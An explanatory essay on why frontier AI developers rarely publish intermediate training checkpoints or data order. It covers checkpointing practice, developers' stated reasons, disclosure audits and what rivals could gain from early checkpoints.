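# Why frontier AI developers do not publish intermediate training checkpoints

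## What a training run saves and what can be published

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text for weeks or months. During training, the software regularly saves a copy of the parameters to disk, called a checkpoint. An intermediate checkpoint is one saved before the end of a training stage, when the final weights are produced. A long run produces hundreds of checkpoints. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, publish none or almost none of theirs. They also don't publish the order in which they train their models on the text. Researchers want both so they can study training dynamics, which is how a model's abilities, internal structure and behaviour change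 during training.

### One run from start to finish

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has documented its Olmo 3 models in enough detail for a reader to follow a single training run from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of two sizes, the larger with 32 billion parameters, or weights. The first and longest stage of the larger model's training was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The weights begin as random numbers. The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds them to the model in batches, here of 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software measures how far these probabilities were from the correct answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce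 the error. One batch and one adjustment make a step. Ai2 pretrained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about 656,000 steps. The size of a run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 10²⁴ FLOP.

The size of each adjustment depends on the learning rate. In Adam, a widely used training algorithm, the rule for a single weight *w* is roughly

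*w*(new) = *w* − η · *m* / √*v*

where η is the learning rate, *m* is a running average of recent gradients (the gradient measures how fast the error rises as *w* increases) and *v* is a running average of their squares. The software keeps an *m* and a *v* for every weight, and together they make up the optimizer state. The finished model has no use for them, but training cannot resume exactly without them.

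For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, the learning rate rose from zero to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve to about a tenth of that peak. Next came annealing, the last part of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls towards zero, often on selected data. Ai2, which calls this stage midtraining, used 100 billion tokens with a large share of mathematics, code and question-answering. It ran the stage twice, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the two sets of weights. The averaged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher on mathematics than the two models it combined. Training on a further 100 billion tokens adapted the model to long documents. This produced the base model, which is the model after pretraining and before post-training.

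Scores for an earlier Olmo show how much can change in the late stages of training. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of how-to procedures, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.09 at step 9,000, 10.43 at the last step before midtraining, and 22.29 after midtraining. Someone with only the base model could not tell that more than half of its 22.29 came during midtraining.

Post-training turns the base model into a product. Ai2 first fine-tuned the model on worked examples, trying four learning rates in parallel. It then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and software rewards the good ones. Each stage produces its own checkpoints. The process from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster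 of 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), which would cost $2.75 million at two dollars per GPU-hour.

### Why developers save at all

Developers save checkpoints for their own use, and the first reason is that hardware fails. The GPUs in a training job work in lockstep. *SCOUT* (2026) explains that when one process drops out, the others cannot complete the step, so the whole job has to go back to a state that all of them share. When Meta trained Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters on 16,384 GPUs, according to *MoFa* (2025), it had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The run would never have finished without checkpoints. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites figures for Meta and for ByteDance's MegaScale system that put the usual interval between saves in such runs at 30 minutes. At that interval, a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average, which is 4,096 GPU-hours on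 16,384 GPUs. *Checkmate* (2025) puts the waste over the whole Llama run at up to $15 million in cloud prices.

More exact measurements come from South Korea, where several companies trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on 60 machines of eight GPUs each. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 523 saves in 55 days. During pretraining the median gap between saves was 2.23 hours. Twenty-three runs ended abnormally, and each lost just under an hour of work on average. There is a standard formula for how often to save. If a save takes δ seconds, saves come every *T* seconds and failures come on average every *M* seconds, the fraction of time lost is about

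δ/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

and this is smallest when *T* = √(2δ*M*). For Solar Open a save took about 18 seconds and failures came about every 56 hours, which gives an ideal gap of 45 minutes. The operators saved a third as often as that and still lost only 2.2% of their time. The arithmetic, in other words, pushes developers towards more checkpoints. They might of course delete old ones as they go, but Lablup attributes the growth of the shared storage during those weeks mainly to accumulating checkpoint files, so the operators evidently kept a good many.

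Developers also save checkpoints to test them. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han et al., 2024) describes the system that manages checkpoints at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A large job's checkpoint is stored in pieces, one for each GPU, and loading it on a different number of GPUs requires rearranging the pieces. Over six months, ByteDance's platform did this 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to move a model from one training stage to another, and 19,844 times to run evaluations. These counts cover image and video models as well as text models, and they understate recovery because they exclude restarts on an unchanged set of machines. Still, they show that ByteDance routinely tests partly trained models, and a developer that does this has a record of the models' scores as well as the models.

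The remaining use is branching, which means starting a new run from the middle of an old one. Ettinger and colleagues report that while Ai2 was still pretraining Olmo 3, it compared data mixtures for the next stage by training earlier checkpoints on each candidate. In *ArchSpace* (2026), every long-context run restores both the weights and the optimizer state of a selected pretraining checkpoint. Post-training checkpoints can be reused in the same way. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 resumed its reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

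So the files exist, whoever the developer is, and publishing them is a separate decision.

### What a developer can withhold

A training run produces several kinds of record, and a developer can decide separately whether to publish each one.

| Item | What it holds | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The model after post-training | Run it, inspect it, adapt it |
| Base model | The weights after pretraining and before post-training | See what post-training changed, or post-train it differently |
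| Pretraining checkpoints | The weights at earlier steps | Date the appearance of an ability or a fact |
| Post-training checkpoints | The weights during and between the later stages | Find the stage at which a behaviour appeared |
| Optimizer state | The running averages for every weight | Resume training from that point without a jolt |
| Training data | The text itself | Search it for a passage or a test question |
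| Data order | Which examples the model read at which step | Match a change in the model to the text it had just read |
| Logs | The error, learning rate and interruptions over time | See where the run went wrong and recovered |

To an engineer at the company, a checkpoint usually includes more than one row of this table. Wan and colleagues list the weights, the optimizer state, the position of the data loader, the state of the random-number generator, the step count and the learning-rate schedule. A developer that publishes "a checkpoint" may publish only the weights, which are enough to study the model at that step but not to continue the run exactly as the developer would have. A developer can also let outsiders examine unreleased models or checkpoints on terms it sets, without publishing them (evaluator access).

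Some developers release unusual combinations of these materials. Alibaba released the final weights of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model but, as Ettinger and colleagues note, not the base model. Meta published a logbook of the training of OPT, its 2022 model. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a survey of openness and security from ETH Zurich, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) list Spain's ALIA, which has open weights and an open training pipeline but closed data, and Zyphra's Zamba2, which has open weights and data but a closed pipeline. They found no notable case of a developer that opened its data or pipeline but kept the weights closed.

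Almost no outsider could afford to rerun the training, even with the data and the code. Even if they could, they would not recover the missing checkpoints. Zingg and colleagues stress that current frontier training is non-deterministic, so the same pipeline on the same data yields different weights the second time. A rerun would produce checkpoints of a similar model, so the original checkpoints exist only where the developer has kept them.

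### Why the data order matters

Checkpoints alone can show that a model changed between two steps, but not why. Suppose that at step 50,000 a model cannot name the mayor of a small town, and at step 60,000 it can. It may have read the mayor's name for the first time at step 57,000. It may have read the name a dozen times before step 50,000 but retained it only later. Or nothing in the interval mentioned the mayor, and the model got better at answering questions of that form, so it could now state a fact it already held. The checkpoints fit all three explanations equally well. Only the data order shows whether the model read the name between the two steps.

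A copy of the training corpus would not be enough either. It would show that the name occurs somewhere in the text, but not when the model trained on that text, or whether it did at all. For example, the corpus for the standard versions of the Pythia models, from the research collective EleutherAI, contained 334 billion tokens, but each model trained on 300 billion, so the models may never have trained on some of the published text.

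*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) also gives the clearest statement of the demand for a link between checkpoints and data. It lists the conditions a suite of models must meet to be scientifically useful, including one it calls training provenance. Intermediate checkpoints must be available, all models in the suite must train on the same data in the same order, the procedure and its settings must be well documented, and researchers must be able to link each checkpoint "with the exact data seen up to that checkpoint". The Pythia suite meets this condition. EleutherAI saved each model before the first step, at ten points among the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 checkpoints. Every batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and EleutherAI supplies a tool that reconstructs the contents of any batch. In the mayor example, the 10,000 steps would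 cover 21 billion tokens, all of them searchable, and the checkpoints in between would narrow the search to about 2 billion.

Matching checkpoints to the order of the training data allows findings that neither could give alone. Biderman and colleagues counted how often the terms in a set of test questions had occurred in the training text up to each checkpoint. From about step 65,000, 45% of the way through the run, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more were more accurate on questions whose terms had occurred more often. Earlier checkpoints did not show this pattern. This is a correlation, and showing that a given text caused a given change requires retraining on altered text as well as knowing the data order. Biderman and colleagues also retrained models over the last 7% and the last 21% of the run with most pronouns changed to feminine forms, and the models' scores on a test of gender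 bias fell.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open developers

Three years on, the field has not adopted Pythia's condition as a standard. Zingg and colleagues report "no consensus" on what a pipeline must contain to count as open. They require, at a minimum, documentation and the code for processing the data and for training, evaluating and serving the model. They treat logs, hyperparameters and intermediate checkpoints as optional, so a model can qualify as fully transparent on their definition without intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 goes further and wants to publish the whole "model flow", which its *Olmo 3* announcement defines as every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency behind a model.

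Developers currently fall into three classes, according to whether they publish their models' weights and training data. Closed developers, such as OpenAI with its main GPT models and Anthropic with Claude, offer their models only as a service. Open-weight developers let anyone download the final weights but leave the data and training process largely unpublished. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build Olmo, names Moonshot AI and Zhipu among these developers, with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as their releases last summer. Fully open developers release models with their weights, training code and all or most of their training data. Examples include Ai2's Olmo 3 and the models of the Marin project, which began at Stanford. The fully open models that Ettinger and colleagues use for comparison have up to 70 billion parameters.

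The classes have no sharp borders, and they fit models better than companies. OpenAI, for example, released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. NVIDIA publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models but holds some back. Lambert therefore treats them as the prime example of a position in between, while Zingg and colleagues count Nemotron 3 as fully transparent. Closed and open-weight developers differ less on checkpoints than those labels suggest. Moonshot and Zhipu release their final weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their final models, but a download of the final weights contains none of the checkpoints saved earlier in the run.

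## What developers have said and what their conduct shows

Developers have given public reasons for holding back weights, training data and methods, but have said almost nothing about intermediate checkpoints. Most explanations of why they withhold checkpoints are therefore extrapolations from statements about something else, or inferences from what the companies release.

### OpenAI on GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was withholding the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It accepted that other researchers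 could reproduce the work, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion of what laboratories should publish.

In May of that year OpenAI named its approach "staged release", meaning that it would publish a family of models gradually and assess the effects after each one. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), it released four sizes over nine months. All were finished models, ranging from about 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so researchers could compare the sizes but could not follow any model through its training.

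OpenAI's reason for releasing smaller models would also have justified publishing early checkpoints. It released the second-smallest model because it judged the risk of misuse to be substantially lower than for the largest, which wrote coherent text more easily. A checkpoint from early in the largest model's run also writes worse text than the finished model. If misuse had been its only concern, OpenAI could have published early checkpoints months before the final weights, as it did with the smaller models.

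By November the concern had faded. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from the largest GPT-2 model at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the largest model too. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) adds that work with outside partners had given OpenAI more confidence. Once the final weights were public, weaker checkpoints from the same run could hardly have added to the danger, yet OpenAI released only the finished model and code in November.

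### OpenAI on GPT-4

Four years later OpenAI gave a second reason. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as grounds for giving no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method "or similar". The list does not mention checkpoints, but publishing one would have revealed some of the listed details, because a file of weights shows how many parameters a model has and how they are arranged.

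The Foundation Model Transparency Index's *OpenAI* (2024), a scorecard on what the company disclosed about GPT-4, quotes the same sentence as grounds for a zero on at least ten separate questions, including the size of the dataset, the length of development and the carbon emissions. OpenAI did acknowledge that transparency has scientific value, and it planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing that value against competition and safety.

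At the time of the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more capable (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He also ranked competition above safety when speaking to Fortune, which reported that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate its achievement quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*).

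Vincent also raised other people's suggestion that OpenAI was hiding its training data for fear of copyright suits. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. OpenAI's stated reason for withholding the data is therefore commercial.

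These interviews are good evidence of how one company ranked its reasons in March 2023, when, by Sutskever's own account, it could not yet point to much safety risk. They are weak evidence about the present and about checkpoints, which neither article mentions.

### DeepSeek on DeepSeekMoE

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, seems to have come closest to giving a direct answer. It posted DeepSeekMoE, a 16-billion-parameter model, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model files and users can leave questions. The researcher Rylan Schaeffer asked for intermediate checkpoints there in a post titled *Intermediate Pretraining Checkpoints?* By May 2024, he had received the reply "We don't have plans for this release." The "we" suggests that the writer spoke for DeepSeek.

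The reply gives no reason and is not a statement of policy. DeepSeek had already released intermediate checkpoints of an earlier model, so it knew how to do it and had once thought it worth doing. A fixed principle against publishing checkpoints is therefore an unlikely explanation. Cost, a lack of interest and a new wish for secrecy are all possible explanations.

Other developers may have answered similar requests, since a short reply posted with a model's files is easy to overlook. But people who explain why Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Alibaba withhold checkpoints mostly infer the reasons from statements about weights and methods.

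Second-hand accounts also describe how Google DeepMind and Anthropic decide whether to publish research papers. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with laboratory staff, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The report also said the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or show its Gemini models in a bad light. A researcher at Anthropic told the essay's author that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weighed how useful a result would be against the effort of publishing it. Although these accounts concern papers, and a checkpoint does not have to be written up, they add two motives that OpenAI did not give for GPT-4 and that could apply to checkpoints, avoiding embarrassment and saving effort.

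### The argument from conduct

With so little said, the best evidence is what developers do. Open-weight developers are more informative here than closed ones, because they have already given away the thing a closed developer sells. The argument goes like this:

1. An open-weight developer lets anyone download a model's final weights.
2. The same developer withholds that model's intermediate checkpoints.
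3. Its reason must therefore apply to the checkpoints, and apply to the final weights much less or not at all.
4. The wish to keep the model out of other people's hands applies to the final weights at least as strongly as to the checkpoints.
5. So that wish is not the reason.

Most open-weight developers do not publish intermediate checkpoints, though some do. In December 2023, *Towards Fully Transparent Open-Source LLMs* introduced LLM360, a project to publish every part of a training run, and criticized most developers for releasing only final weights or the code to run them. Large open-weight developers still mostly release only the final weights.

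OpenAI's later history supports the argument too. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about being open, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports. That August it released gpt-oss, but only the final weights. OpenAI had changed its mind about publishing the weights of a model of this kind, but not about publishing the intermediate checkpoints.

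If the argument is sound, four possible reasons for withholding checkpoints remain. Checkpoints might show rivals how the developer trained the model. They might also expose what was in the training data. They cost money to store and serve, and perhaps too few people want them.

### What the argument fails to rule out

The conclusion does not apply to closed developers. Protecting the finished model's weights is still a reason for Anthropic and Google DeepMind to withhold checkpoints, though not for DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. It may be the only reason they need, since a checkpoint from late in a run can be close to the finished model. The conduct of open-weight developers suggests which reasons might remain if Anthropic published Claude's weights, but it cannot show that Anthropic holds any of them now.

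Premise 4 also has exceptions. Developers usually wait until post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so a pretraining checkpoint may be less capable than the final model but also more likely to comply with such requests. A developer could therefore consider the final weights safe enough to publish but not an earlier checkpoint. Alibaba may have withheld the base model of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 for this reason, but it could just as well have wanted to protect its training recipe. Misuse therefore remains a possible reason for open-weight developers to withhold checkpoints, at least those from before safety training.

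Developers might also have reasons beyond the four listed. Checkpoints could embarrass a developer by showing a failed stretch of training, or a test score that jumped just after the model trained on the test questions. A developer's conduct would not show whether it wanted to avoid embarrassment or protect its recipe, because in both cases it would publish the finished model and keep the checkpoints private.

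Checkpoints may be unavailable because they were lost or deleted, but the argument assumes that someone decided to withhold them. In *Why is there no intermediate checkpoint between 500B-1300B?*, a user called siqi-zz asked about a gap in the published series for a small model. The developer, which wanted its checkpoints to be public, replied that the files were missing "because of a screw-up" and that the team had lost a range of data. If a company that publishes only final weights had lost or deleted the rest, outsiders could not distinguish this from a decision to withhold them unless the company told them.

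A handful of researchers have asked developers for intermediate checkpoints, which is rough evidence against the idea that nobody wants them. Schaeffer also approached another developer, asking in *Adding intermediate checkpoints?* for the versions from before 800 billion tokens. In *Intermediate checkpoints for research purposes*, the user maveriq asked for checkpoints at 10 to 50 billion tokens, so that people with little computing power could compare them with small models of their own. Another user in that discussion asked for the checkpoints behind a graph on the developer's blog that plotted results every 100,000 steps. Still, a company might reasonably think so few researchers too small a group to bother with.

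For some other developers, a single request has been enough reason to publish intermediate checkpoints. In *Add intermediate checkpoints?*, ethanc8 asked for more checkpoints of OLMo 2. Ai2's team replied that it was already uploading them, and later confirmed that all those from the second stage of training were available. After przvl made a similar request in *Intermediate checkpoints*, a Hugging Face team added checkpoints at every 2,000 steps. Both teams also publish their training data, so they have little to protect in their data or training recipe. However, their models are far smaller than frontier models and supporting research is part of their purpose, so a commercial developer might weigh the same request differently.

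### What disclosure audits add

Cost is easier to judge as a reason for withholding checkpoints when a developer also leaves out information that costs almost nothing to publish. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model entries from 17 families against 24 requirements for disclosing how the developer pretrained the model. Each entry is one release or several variants that share a report. The requirements cover the origin, processing and composition of the data, the computing resources and the training methods. The audit does not cover OpenAI's GPT-4 or other closed models.

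The requirements come from the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on a wider range of matters, including how people use their models. According to Islam and Zaman, the index recorded improvements in 2024 and renewed declines in 2025, with lasting gaps on data and compute. Neither the index nor the audit directly measures whether developers release checkpoints, and EleutherAI earned no points in the audit for Pythia's.

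The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 requirements on average, and the 14 open-source entries, which correspond roughly to fully open models, met 16.07. The highest open-weight score was 10, and the lowest open-source score was 14. Part of this gap comes from how Islam and Zaman sorted the entries. They used outsiders' access to the code and data, which several of the requirements also cover.

Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 gave the size of the training corpus, but only five adequately described how the developer had acquired the data, and none provided the training code. A list of data sources fits on a page, and training code is a tiny fraction of the size of one checkpoint. If the cost of hosting large files were the main obstacle, developers would have little reason to leave these out. Their omission suggests that developers are more concerned about revealing the training recipe or the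 data.

It does not prove secrecy, though. None of the 14 open-source entries met the requirement to break the data down by language, and only three met the one for subject area, although these developers had opened their data or documented it in detail. They had little to hide but had not written the breakdown in the required form, and some of the open-weight developers' omissions may be of the same kind.

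Disclosure has not clearly improved over time, either. Islam and Zaman compared each entry with the previous one in the same family. Across 24 comparisons, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. This is weak evidence of a decline, because if rises and falls were equally likely, 17 changes would include at least 11 falls about one time in six. DeepSeek shows the steadiest decline. Its first three entries each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3, ending with V4-Flash. But Islam and Zaman credited older documentation only where the newer release explicitly said it still applied. A developer could therefore lose points by keeping the same practices without saying so, and DeepSeek's falling score need not mean that it decided to hide more.

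Meta's Llama models offer a hint about which of the remaining reasons matters. For the first Llama, Meta named its data sources and the share of each. From Llama 1 to Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, its score on acquiring data fell from 2 to 1 to 0, while its score on processing data went from 3 to 0 and back to 3. By Llama 3.1, Meta was again explaining how it filtered and cleaned its text, but it no longer gave a comparable list of sources. A company worried mainly about its recipe would more likely have hidden the filtering, which takes skill and experiment to get right, so Meta's choice looks more like caution about the data itself. The evidence is thin because it rests on three releases from one developer, and because the proportions of Meta's sources are also part of the recipe.

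## What rivals could learn or reuse from checkpoints

OpenAI cited competition when it withheld the details of GPT-4. To explain why a developer withholds intermediate checkpoints in particular, the commercial argument needs three premises:

1. Intermediate checkpoints hold information or value that the final weights lack.
2. Rivals could use it.
3. The developer would lose more to those rivals than it would gain in goodwill, hiring and outside research.

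A rival could continue training from a checkpoint without repeating the earlier steps, or study a series of checkpoints to work out the developer's training recipe. Researchers have tested reuse directly, mostly on small models, but the risk that checkpoints would reveal the recipe is largely conjecture.

### Restarting a finished model

Annealing improves a base model but makes it awkward to train further. The learning rate has fallen close to zero, so anyone who wants the model to absorb much new text has to raise the rate again. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this does harm even when the new text is similar to the old. After training on 300 billion tokens, a model continued on text from the same collection. Its error rose in every run that raised the learning rate from its minimum, and was slow to fall again.

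A checkpoint from before annealing avoids this if the developer used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 both followed such a schedule. The developer can anneal from any checkpoint in the constant phase or continue training from it at the same learning rate. But if it decides to train for longer after annealing has begun, it has to return to the checkpoint from before annealing, which outsiders with only the final weights don't have.

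Companies already build on other developers' finished weights, which are evidently a good enough starting point for some commercial purposes. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes how the e-commerce company continued training public models, including two of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models. Shopify kept the learning rate constant, tested a few of its own checkpoints and annealed from the best one. During annealing, three measures of search and recommendation quality rose from 0.311 to 0.319, from 0.317 to 0.339 and from 0.208 to 0.253, although Shopify changed the data at the same time.

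Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, argue for starting from an earlier checkpoint. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from a target subject such as mathematics. For some models, they completed pretraining, discarded the optimizer state and started a new learning-rate cycle on the target text, which is how people usually fine-tune a downloaded model. They trained others on one continuous schedule and introduced the target text during the final learning-rate decay, called annealing. To match these, the restarted models would have needed 6.4 times as much target text in mathematics, 9.9 times as much in code and 2.8 times as much for following instructions. Kotha and Liang think the restart probably caused the gap, and they ask developers to publish the weights and optimizer state from just before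 annealing. But their models were too small to beat chance on ordinary benchmarks, so these multiples are a poor guide to what a large company would save.

The optimizer state is probably the easier of the two to do without. Tian and colleagues set Adam's running average of squared gradients to keep 95% of its old value at each step, so it mostly reflects roughly the last 20 steps. A rival using that setting could rebuild the average by running a few hundred batches through the model before changing any weights. Withholding the optimizer state would therefore give a developer little protection if it published the weights.

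### Models that have trained for too long

An earlier checkpoint is sometimes better to fine-tune than the last one in a run. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned public checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360's Amber-7B. They used two instruction-following datasets and one that teaches a model to answer questions about images, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint.

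Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving until the end of its training on 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on one of the instruction datasets, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, the fine-tuned final checkpoint did about as well as the one from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect "catastrophic overtraining", although the losses here were small.

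The harm from further training did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 170 tokens per parameter. If this ratio determines when further training becomes harmful, many of the largest models may be far from that point.

The public checkpoints also confounded two factors, because later checkpoints had both trained on more text and reached a lower learning rate. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and annealed the learning rate to zero for each. The models that had trained for longer still lost more of their general ability when fine-tuned. Even with the best learning rate for each task, too much pretraining eventually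 raised the fine-tuned models' error on general web text for four of the six tasks. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) also annealed each model fully, and found that some reasoning scores of their 1-billion-parameter models fell once pretraining passed 160 billion tokens.

Annealing seems to add to the problem. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, added random noise to the weights of published checkpoints and measured how much the models' predictions changed. For Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, this sensitivity stayed flat during the constant phase of the learning rate, then climbed steeply once the rate began to fall. SmolLM3 also began to forget much more during fine-tuning at the same point. In the simplest form of gradient descent, training with a learning rate η cannot settle where the curvature of the error surface exceeds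 2/η. Cutting η to a tenth raises that limit tenfold, so the weights can come to rest in a much narrower valley, and an ordinary fine-tuning step may throw them out of it. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this link is correlational, and most of their models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested what happens in practice without annealing. Before fine-tuning, their models with 1 and 8 billion parameters scored 1.7 and 0.8 points, respectively, below the best annealed models of the same size. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above.

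So a checkpoint from before annealing appears to be a better starting point, but for ordinary fine-tuning the advantage at 8 billion parameters is about one point. It might be larger for someone adding a lot of new text. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports on further training of one of NVIDIA's base models in Indian languages. The model's score on MILU, a test in those languages, rose from 40.6 to 53.5, while its score on the English test MMLU-Pro fell from 64.8 to 55.4. Without a matching run from an earlier checkpoint, it is unclear how much of that nine-point loss came from starting with finished weights.

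Finished weights also have an advantage over earlier checkpoints, because they include what the model learned during annealing. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 62.5 to 67.1 during an annealing phase that used little more than 1% of its training tokens. A rival that starts from a checkpoint saved before annealing has to find comparable annealing data itself.

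### The saving on a run of 100 units

Suppose pretraining a model takes 100 units of compute, and annealing begins after 80. The developer publishes the checkpoint from that point, and a rival has annealing data of similar quality. The rival might want a comparable base model, or a variant trained for an extra 10 units on the rival's own text before annealing. Suppose also that restarting from the finished weights wastes 5 units while the model recovers from the higher learning rate.

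| What the rival wants | Final weights | Cost without the checkpoint | Cost with the checkpoint | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comparable base model | Secret | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| A comparable base model | Public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A variant with its own text | Secret | 110 | 30 | 80 |
| A variant with its own text | Public | 35 | 30 | 5 |

The 5 is invented, and the real figure could be negative if the rival's annealing data were worse than the developer's. It would have to reach 80 for the checkpoint to be worth as much to a rival that can download the finished base model as to one that cannot. The table assumes that "public" includes the base model. When a developer releases a model without its base model, as Alibaba did with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, an earlier checkpoint would save a rival more.

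In practice, annealing often takes less than 20% of the run. The runs that Tian and colleagues compared used 400 billion of 10.6 trillion tokens for annealing, or just under 4%. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil model, reports 6.5 billion of 50 billion tokens, or 13%. If annealing began at unit 96, the checkpoint from just before it would save a rival 96 units when the final weights are secret.

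A series of checkpoints could also save some of the remaining cost, because averaging their weights imitates annealing. If a rival averages five checkpoints from the constant phase equally, the training before the first checkpoint counts in full. The changes made between the first and second count at 80%, because four of the five checkpoints include them. The next three sets of changes count at 60%, 40% and 20%, so later changes count less, much as they would under a falling learning rate. When Tian and colleagues averaged checkpoints of a 16-billion-parameter model in this way, the result scored 1.3 points higher across their benchmarks than the same model after conventional annealing. However, their checkpoints had already been trained on the special annealing data. A rival averaging checkpoints from before the change of data would get only the effect of the schedule.

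A closed developer that published a late checkpoint would give away most of a model that it sells. Its largest competitors might not want the checkpoint, since they would have to give up their own base models to build on it, but a company that could never afford the first 80 units might want it. Reuse is a weak reason for an open-weight developer to withhold checkpoints if it has already published its base model.

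### What a series of checkpoints shows about the recipe

The recipe matters more to an open-weight developer, since the final weights do not reveal all of it. A rival could probably infer the shape of the learning-rate schedule from a series of checkpoints, because the weights move less between saves as the rate falls. The estimate would be rough, because the distance also depends on how consistently successive updates move the weights in the same direction. The noise test used by Rofin and colleagues offers another way to find the start of annealing. They already knew the schedules of the models they tested, so they did not have to infer one from the jump in sensitivity, but doing so looks feasible.

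Changes in the data mixture show up in test scores. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows OLMo-2-1B through training and finds that its accuracy rose during annealing from 2% to 37% on addition and from 27% to 60% on the easier ARC questions. The paper infers that the annealing data probably emphasized tasks like those in the tests. A rival could make the same guess about an undisclosed mixture, but would not learn which documents the developer used or in what proportions.

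Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, tried to recover the proportions. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two small older language models, on 5,000 examples at a time, drawn from known categories in known shares. They then interpolated between the weights before and after fine-tuning, and calculated at each point which categories would push the model in the direction it had moved. Their best estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. When they used the real intermediate checkpoints instead of interpolated ones, the errors rose to 7.4 and 12.1 points. In this experiment, access to the intermediate checkpoints did not improve on estimates made from the first and last weights alone, which counts against the first premise of the commercial argument. But fine-tuning on a handful of known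 categories is far simpler than pretraining on a large part of the web, and recovering the training text itself is a different problem.

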